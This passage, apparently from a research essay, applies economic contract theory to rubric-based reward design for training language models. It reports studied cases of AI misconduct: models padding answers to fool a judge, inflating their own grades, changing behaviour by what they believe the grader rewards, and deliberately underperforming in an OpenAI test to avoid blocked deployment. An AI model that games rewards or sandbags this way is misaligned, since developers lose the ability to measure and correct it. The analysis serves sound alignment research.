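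The developer applies the current rubric to every output in a round, even where it seems wrong, and uses discretion only to revise it between rounds. After the case of the missing interval, for example, the developer could add a criterion on interactions. If the model then began to invent interactions, the developer could revise the rubric again to deduct points for false warnings.

For example, in one work that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, researchers saw models add unnecessary material that fooled the judge, including long assessments of their own answers. They proposed new criteria to penalise this. Few people would have thought of these criteria before seeing the outputs.

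Revision can also increase error, as Frankel and Kartik's model shows. In the earlier toy example, a judge who kept refitting the weight on a gameable measure ended up with a larger error than one who committed to a lower weight. A developer that refits its rubric's weights to each round's outputs will also end up with a larger error, however strictly it applies each version. Adding a criterion that nobody had thought of is different because it brings in information the earlier rubric lacked. The developer could therefore allow new criteria between rounds but limit reweighting of features that a model can easily inflate.

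A developer can also repair a rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial methods to do this. If the repairs work, the developer can commit to the rubric for longer, but it has to anticipate the defects that training would have exposed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric. To measure hacking, it has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers and counts the criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. It also tracks the score on the full rubric, since a method could appear to reduce hacking just by slowing training.

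### Judging after the consequences

A rater can judge advice immediately or after someone has acted on it. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a laptop has a particular port. A confident "yes" is pleasing, so the shopper may give it a thumbs-up and only discover that it was false when the laptop arrives. A model trained on immediate ratings would therefore learn to say yes, and collecting the ratings a week later would teach it to check first.

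Hindsight feedback of this kind makes persuasion less rewarding, because raters can compare an answer with what happened. It works best when the consequences come quickly and clearly reflect the quality of the advice. The drug interaction is a harder case. Suppose it harms one patient in 20, and 70% of patients initially prefer an answer that reassures them to one that warns them. If all the harmed patients come to prefer the warning and nobody else changes their mind, 66.5% will still prefer the reassuring answer a week later. Telling every patient about the danger before they rate would probably change many more minds than waiting.

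Outcomes can also mislead raters in the other direction. A patient who follows good advice and has a rare bad reaction may blame the advice. A developer could limit this, while still using later evidence, by deciding in advance when to ask raters and what to ask them. For example, the question could be whether the product had the feature the answer described, instead of whether the shopper was happy.

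Waiting to see an answer's consequences slows training, so a developer might use a second model to predict them and show raters the predictions. The ratings would then be only as good as the predictions, and training could favour answers whose problems the second model fails to predict.

### Testing the assumptions about the agent

The economic arguments for rules and for discretion make assumptions about agents that hold only partly for a model in training.

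**Fixed preferences.** Alonso and Matouschek assume that the agent's bias is fixed, so the best the principal can do is limit the agent's choices. A developer can try to remove a model's bias by training, and Alonso and Matouschek's result about which limits are best doesn't apply to a bias that can be changed. Training can also create unwanted preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Limits on what a model may do are still useful when training has failed to remove a bias or the developer doesn't know about it.

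The assumption that the agent knows the contract usually fails in training, because the model has to infer the scoring rule from its effects. A developer can make the assumption hold by showing the model the rule. In *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026), for example, one AI model questions a user about what they want, turns the answers into a weighted rubric before work begins, and gives it to the models that do the work. Announcing a new rule without showing it to the model won't change the behaviour of a model that runs on habit. Kydland and Prescott's householders stop building on the flood plain once they believe there will be no dams, but a habit-driven model changes only after many outputs have scored differently. Kydland and Prescott's conclusion about commitment still holds for such a model, because scores shape its later outputs.

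Economists assume that agents find the choice that rewards them most, called the best response. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. Giving itself full marks always earns the model at least as much reward as grading honestly, and strictly more unless the answer is perfect. The paper's experiments found the grade inflation this predicts. With ordinary rules, training may take a long time to find the best response or may miss it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the model lost the ability to follow the other format in four training runs but not in the fifth, though the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

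Frankel and Kartik's exact weights therefore don't apply to a model that has only partly learned to game a measure. A developer can stop training early and keep using the model, whereas an employer who ends a contract before the employee learns to cheat also loses the employee's good work. In the medical experiment with the weaker judge, stopping at step 200 would have avoided the later decline on HealthBench.

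**Risk aversion.** Training raises average reward, so a model behaves like an agent who doesn't mind risk. Ederer and colleagues' argument for uncertain weights fails here because it depends on risk aversion, as does Holmstrom and Milgrom's reason for weakening incentives when measurement is noisy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured work still applies. If criteria have equal weights and the developer drops a fixed number at random, the average reward is exactly what the full rubric would give. Any benefit from rubric dropout must then have another cause, perhaps that changing scores make it harder for the model to learn to exploit one loophole.

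**Freedom to decline.** An employer has to offer enough pay to make the job worth taking, including compensation for any risk. A model can't turn down training, so the developer doesn't have to offer an equivalent of the basic wage in those contracts or compensate the model for the risk it bears. But a model that believes it is being trained or tested could hold back. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The share of responses with misaligned actions (here, deliberate underperformance) rose from 1.7% at a late stage of o3's capabilities training to 10.8% in the released model. Withholding an ability weakens the developer's control in a similar way to leaving a job, though the two aren't the same.

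Raising a model's reward costs nothing, unlike raising a contractor's pay, so Garbuz and colleagues' trade-off between paying more and inspecting more disappears. But their scheme of rare inspections and huge rewards wouldn't work well on a habit-driven model. The usual form of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by 100 changes nothing. The model also learns nothing from questions that nobody grades. The real expense is accurate grading. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason developers still use weak judges.

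Free rewards also don't make it safe to apply a well-known result by the economist Gabriel Carroll to AI. As UK AISI explains, Carroll showed in 2015 that a principal who doesn't know everything an agent can do should use a linear contract, under which pay rises in fixed proportion to output. The result holds only if the agent can't do anything, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. UK AISI doesn't want to assume that about AI, and it asks what arrangement would be best when the principal has to weigh a model's usefulness against the chance of serious harm.

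A developer can be more credible than most governments or employers, because it can use code to carry out its promise about scoring. If the code works, a model that acts from habit responds to the promised scores without having to trust anyone. But a model that acts on beliefs can't inspect the code and may misjudge what its graders reward. Højmark and colleagues changed such beliefs with deliberately false documents. So even if a developer keeps its promise not to penalise confessions, a model that has read otherwise might still expect to be penalised for confessing.
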